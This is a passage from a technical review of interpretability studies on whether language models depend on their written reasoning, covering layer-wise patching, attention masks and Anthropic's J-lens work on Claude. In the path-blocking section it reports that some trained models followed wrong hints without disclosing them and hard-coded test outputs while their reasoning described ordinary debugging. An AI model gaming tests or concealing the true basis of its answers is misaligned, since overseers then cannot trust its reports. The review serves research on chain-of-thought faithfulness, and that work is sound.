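Patching the fact in the prompt is the most direct change to the chain, but even this doesn't always produce the predicted answer, so its success rate serves as a rough ceiling. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane report that patches to the written steps reach about 96% of this ceiling. The published percentages work out to 93%, but the difference is too small to matter here.

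Another control patched in a name that came from a different question and appeared in none of the prompt's facts. The model answered with that name in only 1–15% of cases. So a patched name doesn't usually become the answer directly, and the model seems to need a fact that it can look up next.

So for these questions, the models' answers depend on most of the written steps. This task makes that result more likely, because the prompt requires every step and each step depends on the one before. Both models are also small and come from the same family.

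### Editing the text instead

The usual way to test written reasoning is to edit it. In the example, the researcher replaces "Sarn" with "Pryd" in the text, deletes everything after it and lets the model continue. This kind of edit gave the predicted answer in 88.2% of cases. When Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane compared text editing with patching step by step, they found 111 steps where only text editing changed the answer and 14 where only patching did.

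They conclude that text editing overstates how much the answer depends on the reasoning, by 11.4 percentage points on average. They argue in part that the model may simply be re-reading a text that has become inconsistent. But a model reads its earlier text every time it writes a new token, and this is how a written step normally affects an answer, so it seems odd to count it as a flaw in the test.

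The patches might instead understate the dependence. A patch at layer 8 leaves the lower layers unchanged, so later tokens can still pick up "Sarn" from them. When two names differ in their number of tokens, the method also aligns them at their ends and cuts off the extra tokens. Text editing has neither problem, and its result exceeds the supposed ceiling of 83%, which also comes from patching.

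Patching before the first layer would help settle this. Each vector there reflects only its own token, so for names of equal length, patching amounts to editing the text and the two methods should agree. Moving the patch up one layer at a time would show where they start to differ.

This is also why high scores in the lowest layers are weak evidence about reasoning. Patches at layer 4 (11% of depth) gave the predicted answer 78.3% of the time, but a state at that layer probably still reflects little more than the word itself. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane therefore prefer the result at layer 8. The two scores are so close, though, that the patch at layer 8 may also be largely a swap of words.

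The gap between the methods was 20.2 points on two-step questions and 6.6 points on six-step questions. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane warn that text editing misleads most on easy questions, where the reasoning looks most convincing. Another possible explanation is that the methods differ mainly at the last step, which accounts for half of the patches on two-step questions but only a sixth on six-step questions. If the methods differed by 40 points at the last step and agreed everywhere else, the gaps would be 20 and 6.7 points, with an overall gap of about 10.

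That is a guess from averages, and separate results for each step could easily refute it. But it is somewhat plausible, because copying a name may depend on the word's identity in the lowest layers, which the patch doesn't change, while looking up the next fact may depend on higher layers.

### Longer chains in the smaller model

In Qwen3-4B, the load-bearing rate stayed between 75% and 79% for all question lengths. In Qwen3-1.7B, it fell from 68.4% on two-step questions to 29.7% on six-step questions. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane take this to mean that the smaller model's steps become decorative as the questions get harder.

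The results from text editing make this doubtful. They were only 9 to 19 points higher in this model, so on six-step questions the predicted answer appeared less than half the time even when the altered name was written in the text. The model may well have used the altered name and then made a mistake in a later step. The researchers chose questions for which it could complete the original chain, but it might not be able to complete the altered one. After a change in step 1 of 6, five lookups remain. If each succeeded 85% of the time, the model would reach the predicted answer only 44% of the time.

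The figure for six steps probably also rests on few runs. The margin of error for the smaller model implies about 340 patches from 120 runs, or fewer than three steps per run, so most of the usable questions must have been short. Counting how often the model writes the right *next* step after a patch would be a better test, because it doesn't depend on the chain's length.

### Where the effect ends

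In Qwen3-4B, patching a written step no longer has an effect by layer 20 (56% of depth). In Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 layers, the effect disappears by layers 12–16 (43–57%).

This would happen if, as the model writes step 3, attention in the lower and middle layers brings in the name from step 2. A patch at layer 20 would then be too high up to change which name the model reads. Every new token starts again at the first layer, so the model can read the same step repeatedly, each time in the same range of layers.

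In Qwen3-4B, patching the written steps at layer 8 changes the answer as predicted about three quarters of the time, but patching the same steps at layer 25 has almost no effect. A researcher who tested only layer 25 might report that the model bypasses the written steps.

### One state from the reasoning, placed in a direct answer

Another way to move states is from a run with written reasoning into a run without any. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) ran each of the 1,319 GSM8K test problems twice, first telling the model to reason step by step and then telling it to give only the final number. They then copied the state of a single reasoning token into the last position of the direct-answer prompt, at the same layer, and let the model write.

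Without a patch, Llama 3.1 8B solved 84.6% of the problems when it reasoned and 8.7% when it didn't, while Qwen 2.5 7B solved 89.2% and 19.8%. At least one patch led to the right answer for 99.5% of the problems in Llama and 99.7% in Qwen, including almost all the problems that the models got wrong with reasoning. Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that the states of reasoning tokens often contain enough information to solve the problem, even when the written reasoning fails.

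"At least one" is a very low bar because the team patched from every reasoning token at about half of the layers, which can mean thousands of attempts per problem. In a sample of 100 problems, Llama had roughly 65,000 successful patches, an average of about 650 per problem. When the team replaced the states in these patches with random vectors of the same size, 20.7% still worked. This means vectors with no information about the solution produced about 135 successes per problem, although easy problems may account for many of them.

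A patch can also succeed by changing how the model responds. Many patches made Llama write out its reasoning despite the instruction not to. Llama was right 62.5% of the time when it wrote full reasoning, but 10.8% of the time when it gave just a number, which is barely more often than without a patch.

So the patched state may mostly make the model start explaining, and the model then solves the problem from the question, which is still in the prompt. Other results also suggest this. States from the first quarter of the reasoning worked best (33.6%, compared with 22.0% for the last quarter), although the model has calculated little by then. When the model had enough room to write, patching from one early position at one layer let it solve up to 80% of the problems, close to Llama's normal accuracy with reasoning.

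States from late in the reasoning seem to contain some information about the answer. When Llama gave just a number, it was right 15.3% of the time with states from the last quarter of the reasoning and 9.1% with states from the first.

The success rate doesn't vary much by layer. In Llama, it ranged from 18.2% at layer 5 (16% of depth) to 32.7% at layer 17 (53%). In Qwen, it ranged from 24.4% at layer 7 (25%) to 35.3% at layer 28, the final layer. A patch at the final layer can only change the next token, so in most of these cases it can hardly have supplied the solution. It probably made the model begin with a word instead of a number, and the model continued from that word.

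One control would be to patch in states from reasoning about a different problem. If these worked almost as well, the effect would depend little on the solution.

### Sets of attention heads

Dura and colleagues ran a control of that kind when they copied the outputs of attention heads from runs where the model reasoned first into runs where it answered directly. They patched about 12 heads at once in Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has 24 layers, on 32 simple word problems. The patch comes right after "The answer is", so it can't work by making the model reason first.

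Patching brought the model's next-token predictions closer to its predictions after written reasoning. On a scale from 0 (identical) to about 0.69, the average distance between them fell from 0.39 to 0.24, while random activations left it at 0.40. Activations from a different problem also reduced the distance, but by less. Some of what the patch transfers is therefore specific to the problem, and some is more general, such as a tendency to give a certain type of number.

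Between 70% and 76% of the selected heads were in layers 8–15 (33–63% of depth), with layer 14 (58% of depth) the most common. Only 2–5% were in layers 0–7. But when the team selected heads by their response to random activations, 60–64% were also in layers 8–15, so much of the concentration may just show where the model is easiest to influence at that position. The difference in layers 0–7 is more informative, since 22–25% of the heads selected with random activations were there.

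The heads aren't specific to written reasoning either. Setting one selected group to zero while the model reasoned cut its accuracy from 66% to 0%, while zeroing the same number of random heads cut it to 38%. Zeroing the selected group also cut accuracy on direct answers from 31% to 13%, and on bare equations from 34% to 9%. A model that can't do arithmetic will fail with or without written steps, so the drop to zero is weak evidence that these heads carry the reasoning to the answer.

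### Heads that follow the reasoning

Zhang and colleagues searched for such heads in their three distilled R1 models, which were trained on DeepSeek R1's output. Using 100 maths problems, they measured how much attention each head directed from the answer tokens to the reasoning, and picked the ten highest-scoring heads in each model. These reasoning-focus heads were mostly in layers 8–16 of R1-Llama-8B (25–50% of depth), 14–22 of R1-Qwen-7B (50–79%) and 12–20 of R1-Qwen-1.5B (43–71%).

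As a model writes its answer, the attention of the heads that the team examined moves through the reasoning in the same order. It often stops near words such as "wait", where the model has found a solution and starts to check it. This pattern is more informative than the amount of attention alone, which can be large just because the reasoning is long. For example, one head in layer 0 of R1-Llama-8B also puts a lot of attention on the reasoning, but spreads it almost evenly over punctuation and words like prepositions.

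In one case, a reasoning-focus head helped trace a mistake. R1-Qwen-1.5B had to simplify an expression to the form Ar² + Br + C, and it dropped the constant −24 after writing "C is 0". A head in layer 16 (57% depth) attended strongly to an earlier remark that the r³ term was 0 and could be ignored. The model had apparently confused the constant with the r³ term. Attention averaged over all heads fell mostly on nearby words and did not reveal the connection.

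A head can attend to something that the answer doesn't depend on, and the patches in this work changed whole states rather than these heads. The patching results are still consistent with the heads playing a role, because influence passed from the reasoning to the answer in roughly the same layers. The effect was stronger when the reasoning and the answer both put the result in the same "boxed" format. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model may then recognise a repeated pattern and copy what came next, so part of the effect may come from copying a stated result.

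### Why the bands differ

| Model | What the researchers measured | Main layers | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Patches at a written step | Gone by 20 of 36 | 56% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Patches at a written step | Gone by 12–16 of 28 | 43–57% |
| R1-Llama-8B | Attention from answer to reasoning | 8–16 of 32 | 25–50% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | Attention from answer to reasoning | 14–22 of 28 | 50–79% |
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | Attention from answer to reasoning | 12–20 of 28 | 43–71% |
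| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Heads patched just before the answer | 8–15 of 24 | 33–63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | One state patched into a direct answer | Peak at 17 of 32 | 53% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | One state patched into a direct answer | Peak at 28 of 28 | 100% |

Much of the difference comes from where researchers patch. Because of the handover, the same transfer could show up in an early band of layers when they patch the written step and in a middle or late band when they patch the answer position.

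If patches at the final layer of Qwen 2.5 7B mainly change the first word of the response, the peak there has yet another cause. That result belongs in a comparison of what makes a model start reasoning, and it is weak evidence of where the model uses its reasoning.

The depth can also differ between models. Zhang and colleagues used the same method and problems for all three R1 models, but the heads were much lower in the Llama model than in the larger Qwen model. On the lookup questions, however, the effect ended at a similar relative depth in both Qwen3 models.

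The kind of text may matter too. Lookup chains require particular names in a particular order, but on multiple-choice exam questions, models given a finished reasoning text answer about as well when its sentences are shuffled. Even a text with all its words shuffled is better than none, and keeping groups of about three words together restores much of the remaining benefit. That benefit arises mostly in the early and middle layers. It could come from the model picking up relevant terms and short phrases, which wouldn't require following the argument from step to step.

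A researcher could separate these causes by patching both ends of the transfer in one model on the same questions. If a handover is responsible, the effect of patching "Sarn" in step 2 should fade at about the depth where patches at the token just before the name in step 3 begin to have one. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's questions would suit this test well because each patch has a predicted name for the next step.

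## Checking low layer scores against other tests of written reasoning

When patches to the written reasoning have almost no effect at most layers, there are at least four possible explanations:

- The model doesn't use the reasoning and gets its answer some other way.
- The model uses the reasoning, but later positions have already read it by the layers that the patch changes.
- The model can get the same information from the prompt, so it can lose the reasoning without changing its answer.
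- The test is too weak, for instance because the patch changes one state while the same content remains in several others.

Some other tests don't require choosing a layer, which makes it easier to tell these explanations apart.

### Blocking a whole path

A prompt can influence an answer directly or through the reasoning. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) block one path at a time with an attention mask, which sets chosen attention weights to zero. They stop the answer tokens from attending to the prompt to leave only the path through the reasoning, or from attending to the reasoning to leave only the direct path.

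To measure the damage, they use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, where p is an answer's probability without the mask and q its probability with the mask:

KL = sum over all answers of p × ln(p / q)

Suppose a model normally gives "Yes" a 90% probability and "No" 10%. If blocking the reasoning changes these to 60% and 40%, the KL divergence is 0.23. If blocking the prompt changes them to 85% and 15%, the divergence is 0.01. In this case, the reasoning contains nearly everything needed for the answer, and the prompt alone doesn't.

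The mask avoids the handover problem because it applies at every layer. The answer tokens can't attend to the reasoning at all, whether they would have done so at layer 5 or layer 15.

But masks can also distort the results. When the answer tokens can attend only to the reasoning, they can still get information about the prompt from it, because the reasoning tokens have already attended to the prompt. A hint in the prompt could reach the answer this way even if the written reasoning never mentions it. Blocking attention to the reasoning leaks less information, because the prompt's states can't contain anything from later text. The mask must also cover any tokens between the reasoning and the answer, or information from the reasoning will reach the answer through them.

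In *CASE*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this leak, and one of their results may show how large it can be. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to rely more on its reasoning, then masked the entire question on StrategyQA. With the mask, swapping in a different question while keeping the reasoning text the same changed 65% of the answers, compared with 23% without it. The answer tokens couldn't read the new question, so it probably influenced them through the states of the reasoning tokens. Full masking also hides the statement the model must judge true or false. Accuracy was 71.4% with the whole question masked and 76.6% with 80% of its tokens masked.

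Masking also puts a model in conditions that didn't occur in training. In the arithmetic experiments on Llama, the model failed when it couldn't attend to the marker at the start of the text, and a mask over the whole prompt may cover that marker.

### When the prompt and the reasoning each suffice

Jia and colleagues checked their measures on hinted questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems, using only cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of these cases, compared with 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, so a good measure should rate Qwen3-8B as more faithful. The mask that blocks the reasoning gave the opposite ranking because it changed Qwen3-8B's answers less.

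A plausible reason is that the hint is in the prompt. With the reasoning blocked, the model can still read the hint and give the same answer, even if it openly discussed the hint in its reasoning. The score would then be low because the reasoning is redundant.

KL scores also became unstable when the model was nearly certain of its answer. Jia and colleagues therefore prefer gradients, which estimate how much a tiny change to each token would affect the answer. The share of this sensitivity that falls on the reasoning ranked the two models as expected. But this measure sums sensitivity over all reasoning tokens, so longer reasoning could score higher just because of its length.

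Wang and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B before any extra training give a clearer picture of redundancy. The tests used two sets of multiple-choice science questions, and the answer options stayed visible throughout.

| Test | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, nothing blocked | 92.2% | 86.2% |
| Accuracy, question blocked | 93.4% | 84.4% |
| Answers that change when dots replace the reasoning | 4.2% | 13.6% |
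| Answers that change when different reasoning replaces it | 96.2% | 97.2% |

The model can usually answer without the reasoning, and about equally well without direct access to the question. But replacing the reasoning with text that argued for something else nearly always changed the answer, even though the question was still there. The text clearly affects the answer, though some of this effect may be copying if the new text states its conclusion. A test that only removed the reasoning could miss this effect.

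Models do seem to bypass their reasoning in some cases. Jia and colleagues trained a small Gemma model on arithmetic with hints that were right 75% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it increasingly followed wrong hints but rarely mentioned them. Changing the hint in the prompt came to affect the answer more than changing it in the reasoning. In another experiment, models that had to repair code learned to hard-code the expected outputs of the visible tests, while their reasoning described normal debugging. Several changes to the training made the models disclose the hard-coding more often but didn't stop them from doing it.

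### Early in the text, late in the layers

A sentence can also have no effect because the model had already settled on its answer before writing it. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut off a model's reasoning after each sentence, made the model answer immediately and recorded its confidence. In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, most of the increase in confidence usually came from one sentence, which they call the commitment boundary. The largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest.

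The boundary came after 43–68% of the reasoning tokens in gpt-oss-20b, depending on the benchmark, and after only 13–23% in a Gemma 4 model. Later sentences barely changed the model's confidence, even when the model wrote that it was checking its work. Easy problems alone don't explain this, because Scalena and colleagues left out problems that the model could solve without reasoning.

They also tested the boundary by changing numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition maths problems. The answer stayed the same in 61% of runs when they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, compared with 95% when they changed 20% of the numbers after it.

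This comparison isn't quite fair. The runs with early changes had no later text, while those with late changes still had an intact solution before the boundary. The later text might contain enough to recover the answer if the earlier part were damaged. Corrupting the early part and keeping the rest would test this. When Scalena and colleagues changed half of the later numbers, 28% of the answers changed, so the later text does have some effect. They warn against calling it useless, since it could serve purposes that forced answers don't reveal.

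The commitment boundary is a position in the text, while a reasoning window is a range of layers. The invented scores below show what patching three sentences at three depths of a 32-layer model might produce.

| Layer | Sentence 2 | Sentence 5 (boundary) | Sentence 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (13%) | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 14 (44%) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| 26 (81%) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Sentence 12 scores zero at every layer because the answer has already settled, while all sentences score zero at layer 26 because the handover has already happened. Someone who patched only sentence 12 at layer 26 couldn't tell which caused the zero.

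In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the logit lens on nine models to check whether each model favoured the correct answer at the end of each reasoning step. They then compared this with whether the text had stated that answer yet. The two agreed on 61.9% of steps. In 58.0% of the mismatches, the internal signal hardly moved. Li and colleagues interpret these steps as text written after the model had settled on an answer.

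That share may be too high, because the signal can also be flat when the text has stated the answer but the lens fails to detect it. The behavioural evidence is stronger. Replacing the text of such steps left accuracy almost unchanged, while replacing neighbouring or random steps reduced it more.

The answer became readable mainly in the upper layers, and removing the answer's direction there often had the largest effect. So a model can settle on an answer early in the text and still produce it in the upper layers. The peak in the upper layers may just reflect the model preparing its output, so it is weak evidence of where the model reads its reasoning.

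### Easy and hard questions

How much a model needs its written steps also depends on the question. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took a model's correct solutions, altered one step in each, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. They counted a wrong final answer as error propagation, and a right answer as bypass if the model didn't comment on the altered step.

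The table shows error propagation on GSM8K, MMLU's exam questions and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The model's normal accuracy is in brackets.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

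In Gemma and Llama, errors spread more often on tasks that are harder for the model. The best evidence comes from MMLU, where every subject had the same format and types of alteration. Error propagation in Gemma ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts.

The gap between MMLU and BBH is less certain. Human annotators judged that many of the BBH cases labelled as error propagation were really bypass. In a random sample, they found error propagation in 24% of BBH cases and 15% of MMLU cases. The distilled DeepSeek model doesn't follow the pattern closely, perhaps because it learned during training to check its work. Jia and Mu also kept only its longer solutions, which changed the mix of questions.

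"Bypass" here means only that the model ignored one wrong step. In one of the paper's examples, a step is altered so that someone buys 7 apples instead of 3, and the model still continues with the correct total of 8. It probably does this by going back to the question, but its answer may still depend on the steps it writes next. The 94.5% bypass rate on GSM8K is therefore evidence that single steps are redundant with the prompt, not that the model ignores its reasoning as a whole.

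Jia and Mu also trained probes on Gemma's states around the altered step to predict what the model would do. The probes predicted bypass best at layer 10 of 42 (24% of depth), with 79.4% accuracy, and error propagation best at layer 28 (67% of depth), with 86.2%. This is only weak evidence for two separate windows of layers, because always guessing "bypass" would be right about 67% of the time, and the bypass probes stayed close to 80% over a wide range of layers.

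The probes might also recognise only the type of question. Since nearly all GSM8K cases are bypass, a probe that detects school maths problems would do well. Against human labels, the layer-10 probe scored 66.7%, only six points better than always guessing bypass. Adding the direction for error propagation to the model's states had no clear effect on its behaviour. A stronger intervention with eight directions changed the outcome in 14 of 57 cases of error propagation. The outcome is somewhat predictable from these layers, but there is little evidence that the model determines it there.

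### Removing shared features layer by layer

In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, small networks that express a layer's state as a combination of a few active features from a large learned set. Many of these features match a recognisable concept. The team ran each question with and without written reasoning and identified the features active at the answer position in both runs. They then removed these shared features from the run without written reasoning, one layer at a time, and measured how far the answer's probability fell.

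The layer profiles differed between model families. In the Qwen3 models, the drop was large at most layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, it varied by up to 0.3 between neighbouring layers. On a logic exam, Llama's drop was concentrated in layers 18–20 (56–63% of the model's depth) and 23–25 (72–78%). In Gemma-2-9B, the drop was smaller in the late layers on multiple-choice questions, but smaller in the early layers on GSM8K.

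Removing the same number of random features had almost no effect, so the shared features matter for the answer. But removing the most active features had slightly more effect than removing the shared ones, so much of the result may reflect how active the shared features are. Each family also had its own set of autoencoders, which could explain some of the differences between profiles.

Wang and colleagues call a large drop evidence of faithfulness, but the run they alter contains no written reasoning. A model that ignored its reasoning and answered the same way in both runs would share most of its features between them and could score very high. They also included only questions where both runs gave the same answer, which excludes cases where the reasoning changed the answer. Qwen3-8B scores high on this test and almost zero on the CMI, and neither score shows how much its answers depend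 on its written reasoning.

### Which explanation fits a low score

Earlier use is the most likely explanation for low scores in the upper layers, since handovers appeared in several models and tasks, but it can't explain a low score in the lowest layers.

The best-supported explanation for low scores on easy questions is that the written reasoning adds little to what the model can get from the prompt. Llama's answers to science questions rarely changed without the reasoning, but they usually followed a different argument when given one. A low score on easy questions is weak evidence about harder ones, where the model may need its written steps.

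Showing that a model doesn't use its written reasoning requires more specific evidence, such as an answer that follows a hint the reasoning never mentions. Tests with hinted arithmetic and code repair provide such evidence for some trained models. There is also good evidence that text after the commitment boundary has little influence on the answer, but that evidence doesn't extend to text before the boundary.

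When information can take several routes, it is hard to rule out that a low score comes from a weak test. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studied meaningless filler tokens that improve multiplication in Qwen3-235B and found no single attention path that accounted for the benefit. Blocking only one path in such a case would understate the total effect.

A first check is to replace the whole reasoning text with an argument for a different answer. If the model switches to that answer, it can use written reasoning on that question, and low scores elsewhere need another explanation. If the answer stays the same, the next step is to block the question and see whether the model still reaches its answer from the original reasoning alone. If it does, that suggests the model follows the prompt when the prompt and the reasoning disagree.

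## The middle-layer workspace reported in Claude

A model can also use concepts that it never writes down. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic looked for such concepts in several versions of Claude, the company's own model. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the concepts become readable about 38% of the way through the layers, and near 92% the word the model is about to write replaces them. The team calls this band of layers the workspace, after a theory of conscious access in the human brain. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the results don't show whether Claude feels anything.

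### How the Jacobian lens works

Unlike the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to a middle layer's state directly, Gurnee and colleagues' method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, first converts the state, using the average effect that changes at that layer have on the model's later states:

1. Take a text, a layer and a token position. Calculate how a tiny change to each number in the state there would change each number in the final state, both at the same position and at every later one. This table of effects is called a Jacobian.
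2. Average the tables over all positions and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. The result is a single matrix, J, for each layer.
3. To read a state h, multiply it by J and apply the model's usual normalisation and unembedding.

lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here W is the unembedding matrix, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The output is a ranked list of words. If J leaves the state unchanged, the formula is the logit lens.

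An invented example shows how the conversion can change which word ranks first. Suppose a state has only two numbers, and the unembedding uses the first as the score for "spider" and the second as the score for "the". At some middle layer the state is (1, 3), so the logit lens ranks "the" first. Suppose also that, on average, the first number carries over unchanged to the final layer, while each unit of the second adds 2 to the final layer's first number and 0.5 to its second. Ignoring normalisation, the J-lens converts the state to (1 + 6, 1.5), or (7, 1.5), and ranks "spider" first.

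The averaging is meant to separate what a state generally makes a model likely to say from the state's effect in one prompt. Since the average includes effects on later tokens, a word can rank high even if the model isn't about to write it. For a question that required identifying Mars and then giving its colour, the J-lens listed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successively higher layers. The logit lens also listed "Mars" and "red", but in layers below 58% of the model's depth it gave fragments such as "valea". In the last few layers the two lenses nearly agree.

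At each layer, the J-lens defines a direction, called a J-lens vector, for each token in the vocabulary. A layer has more of these vectors than a state has numbers, so a mixture of enough of them could reproduce almost any state. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of states that a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25, can produce with only positive weights. They then split any state into the nearest point in the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part accounts for at most 10% of the variance of Claude's states.

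The lens can also name only concepts that fit into one token. In a scenario about blackmail, it listed "black".

### Where the band begins and ends

Gurnee and colleagues sampled 25 evenly spaced layers and renumbered them from 0 to 100, so their layer numbers are percentages of depth. They first compared the J-lens vectors of different layers and found that the layers fell into an early, a middle and a late block. Four other measures changed at about the boundaries between these blocks.

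| Measure | Early layers | Middle band | Last layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the lens's top words include the model's next token | Near zero | Rises slowly | Jumps |
| How strongly the lens favours a few words over the rest | Near zero | High | Falls |
| How often a top word stays on top at nearby tokens, compared with chance | Near chance | High | Falls towards chance |
| Share of the state's dimensions that the J-lens vectors spread over | Small | Large | Rises again |

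In the middle band, the lens gives specific words that persist from token to token and mostly aren't the next word. The band's boundaries are approximate because the sampled layers are about four percentage points apart. A change that shows up at 38% could have happened anywhere between 33% and 38%. Gurnee and colleagues warn that the sampling makes the blocks look more sharply separated than they are, and that the transition is more gradual in some models.

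The researchers also warn that the band might be an artifact of the lens, because all of these measures depend on it. Early layers are furthest from the output, so a single average matrix may poorly approximate everything that happens after them. The model might already have usable concepts in those layers that the lens fails to read. The researchers chose the upper boundary after looking at the data, and they have no principled definition that separates a concept in the workspace from a word the model is about to write.

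One test of the lower boundary doesn't need the lens. The team took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a blend of two countries' starting vectors:

blend = (1 − α) × country B + α × country A

They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, and raised α from 0 to 1. At each layer, they measured how far the state had moved along the line from its value for pure B to its value for pure A. In the early layers, the state roughly followed the blend, so a 30% share of country A put it about 30% of the way along. From about 38% of the way through the layers, the state stayed close to its value for one country as α rose, then switched abruptly to its value for the other.

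This is good evidence that something changes in the model as well as in the lens. But the results fit a gradual change better than a single boundary at 38%. The switch became steadily more abrupt between about 21% and 42% of depth, and with the most ambiguous blends, the part of the state outside the J-space often still had not settled around the middle of the stack. The test also covers only country names and provides no evidence about the upper end of the band.

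### Swapping an unstated concept

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude needs the concept of a spider, which the prompt never names. The J-lens lists "spider" in the middle layers. To test whether the answer depends on this concept, Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of the state lay along the vectors for "spider" and "ant", swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the state unchanged. For example, a state with 5 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant" would then have 0.5 of "spider" and 5 of "ant". When they did this at every token position, Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer from 8 to 6.

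They repeated the swap on 50 two-step questions, each time choosing a random replacement from the same category. The answer that fitted the replacement became the model's first choice in 54% of cases for Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three Claude models they tested, and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept, such as "spider" for "ant", took effect earlier than swapping the answers themselves, by a median of about 17% of the model's layers. This suggests that the model uses the concept before it has worked out the answer. If the concept swap worked only because the vector for "spider" happened to contain some of "8", so that exchanging it for "ant" might insert a bit of the new answer directly, both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

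A second experiment tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the state. For 90 two-step questions, the team represented each middle concept without the lens, by averaging states from several prompts that implied it. Only 10–15% of the variance of these representations was in the J-space. Swapping just that part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of cases, and swapping just the rest did so in 28%. When the team swapped the rest while holding the concept's J-space part fixed, the rate fell from 28% to 6%. So on these questions, a small part of the state has most of the effect on the answer, and the rest seems to affect the answer mainly through that part.

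The results are weaker for other kinds of concept. The team swapped countries, months, animals and number words in prompts that asked for different facts about them, such as a country's capital or language. Swaps between countries worked in 42 of 48 cases and swaps between numbers in none. Across all four categories, 76 of 192 swaps worked, rising to 101 at double strength. Swaps failed mostly where the original concept was only weakly present in the lens. Claude may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or in a form that doesn't match the vectors for number words.

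Claude can also carry out a short calculation while it writes about something else. The team told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. At one token midway through the sentence, the lens listed "nine" and then, in higher layers, "seven". Neither number appeared in the text. The team didn't swap these numbers, so the result shows only that they were readable, but the model seems to have been doing a calculation that its text left out.

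### Removing the J-space from fourteen tasks

If Claude needs the J-space for reasoning in general, removing its contents should hurt some tasks much more than others. Gurnee and colleagues found the ten most active J-lens vectors at each token, over a range of layers, and removed the state's component along each of them. They kept the vectors for any words among the ten most likely next tokens, so that the ablation wouldn't simply stop Sonnet 4.5 from saying its answer. The light, medium and heavy versions covered different numbers of layers.

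Even heavy ablation caused almost no loss on five of the fourteen tasks: answering multiple-choice exam questions, finding the odd one out, extracting an answer from a passage, classifying sentiment and judging whether a sentence is acceptable English. On seven others, performance fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5: two-step questions, trivia without answer options, analogies, simple ciphers, translation, summaries and sonnets. Heavy ablation cut accuracy on the two-step questions to nearly zero.

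The team's explanation is that the J-space supports flexible reasoning, which classification and extraction don't require. But in most of the tasks where performance held up, the model picks from a few options or copies from a passage, while in the tasks where it failed, it has to produce the answer itself. Trivia and translation don't obviously require several steps of reasoning. Removing the J-space might therefore damage the production of content at least as much as reasoning. Sparing the most likely next tokens doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't protect words the model plans to write later.

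The controls also don't cover the heavy ablation, which produced the near-zero score on two-step questions. The team compared only the medium ablation with removing random directions in the same layers.

The last two of the fourteen tasks were GSM8K's maths problems with and without written steps. Accuracy fell substantially less with written steps. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a model needs the J-space less for holding intermediate results when it writes them out. That fits Kudo and colleagues' finding that models take each intermediate result from the text they have just written.

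This is encouraging but limited evidence for judging a chain of thought. It suggests that the written steps can replace reasoning the damaged model can no longer do internally, but it doesn't show that an undamaged Claude relies on them. A longer response also gives a damaged model more chances to notice and correct a mistake.

### An outside review and attempts to repeat the results

Anthropic asked Neel Nanda, who leads research on the inner workings of language models at Google DeepMind, to review the work. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), Nanda finds the evidence convincing that models store intermediate concepts in a form that many later components can read, with the swaps on multi-step problems the most persuasive part. But Nanda considers the J-lens a crude way to detect these concepts and expects it to miss some and produce false positives. It seems better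 suited to suggesting explanations for a model's behavior than to confirming them.

Nanda and two junior researchers also rebuilt the lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, from only 25 texts and reproduced several of the findings. On some prompts, however, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the middle concept, so the middle-concept swap could still be working there by inserting part of the answer.

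*JLence*, a separate reproduction on four smaller Qwen and Gemma models, had mixed results. The lens's accuracy at predicting the next token followed the same three-part pattern as in Claude. When Gemma-2-9B was asked for the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower, the J-lens ranked "Paris" first at layer 25 of 42 (60% of depth), six layers before the logit lens did. In the smallest Qwen model, the J-lens already ranked "France" first at layer 6 of 28 (21%), well below the 38% where Claude's band starts, so that figure shouldn't be applied to other models.

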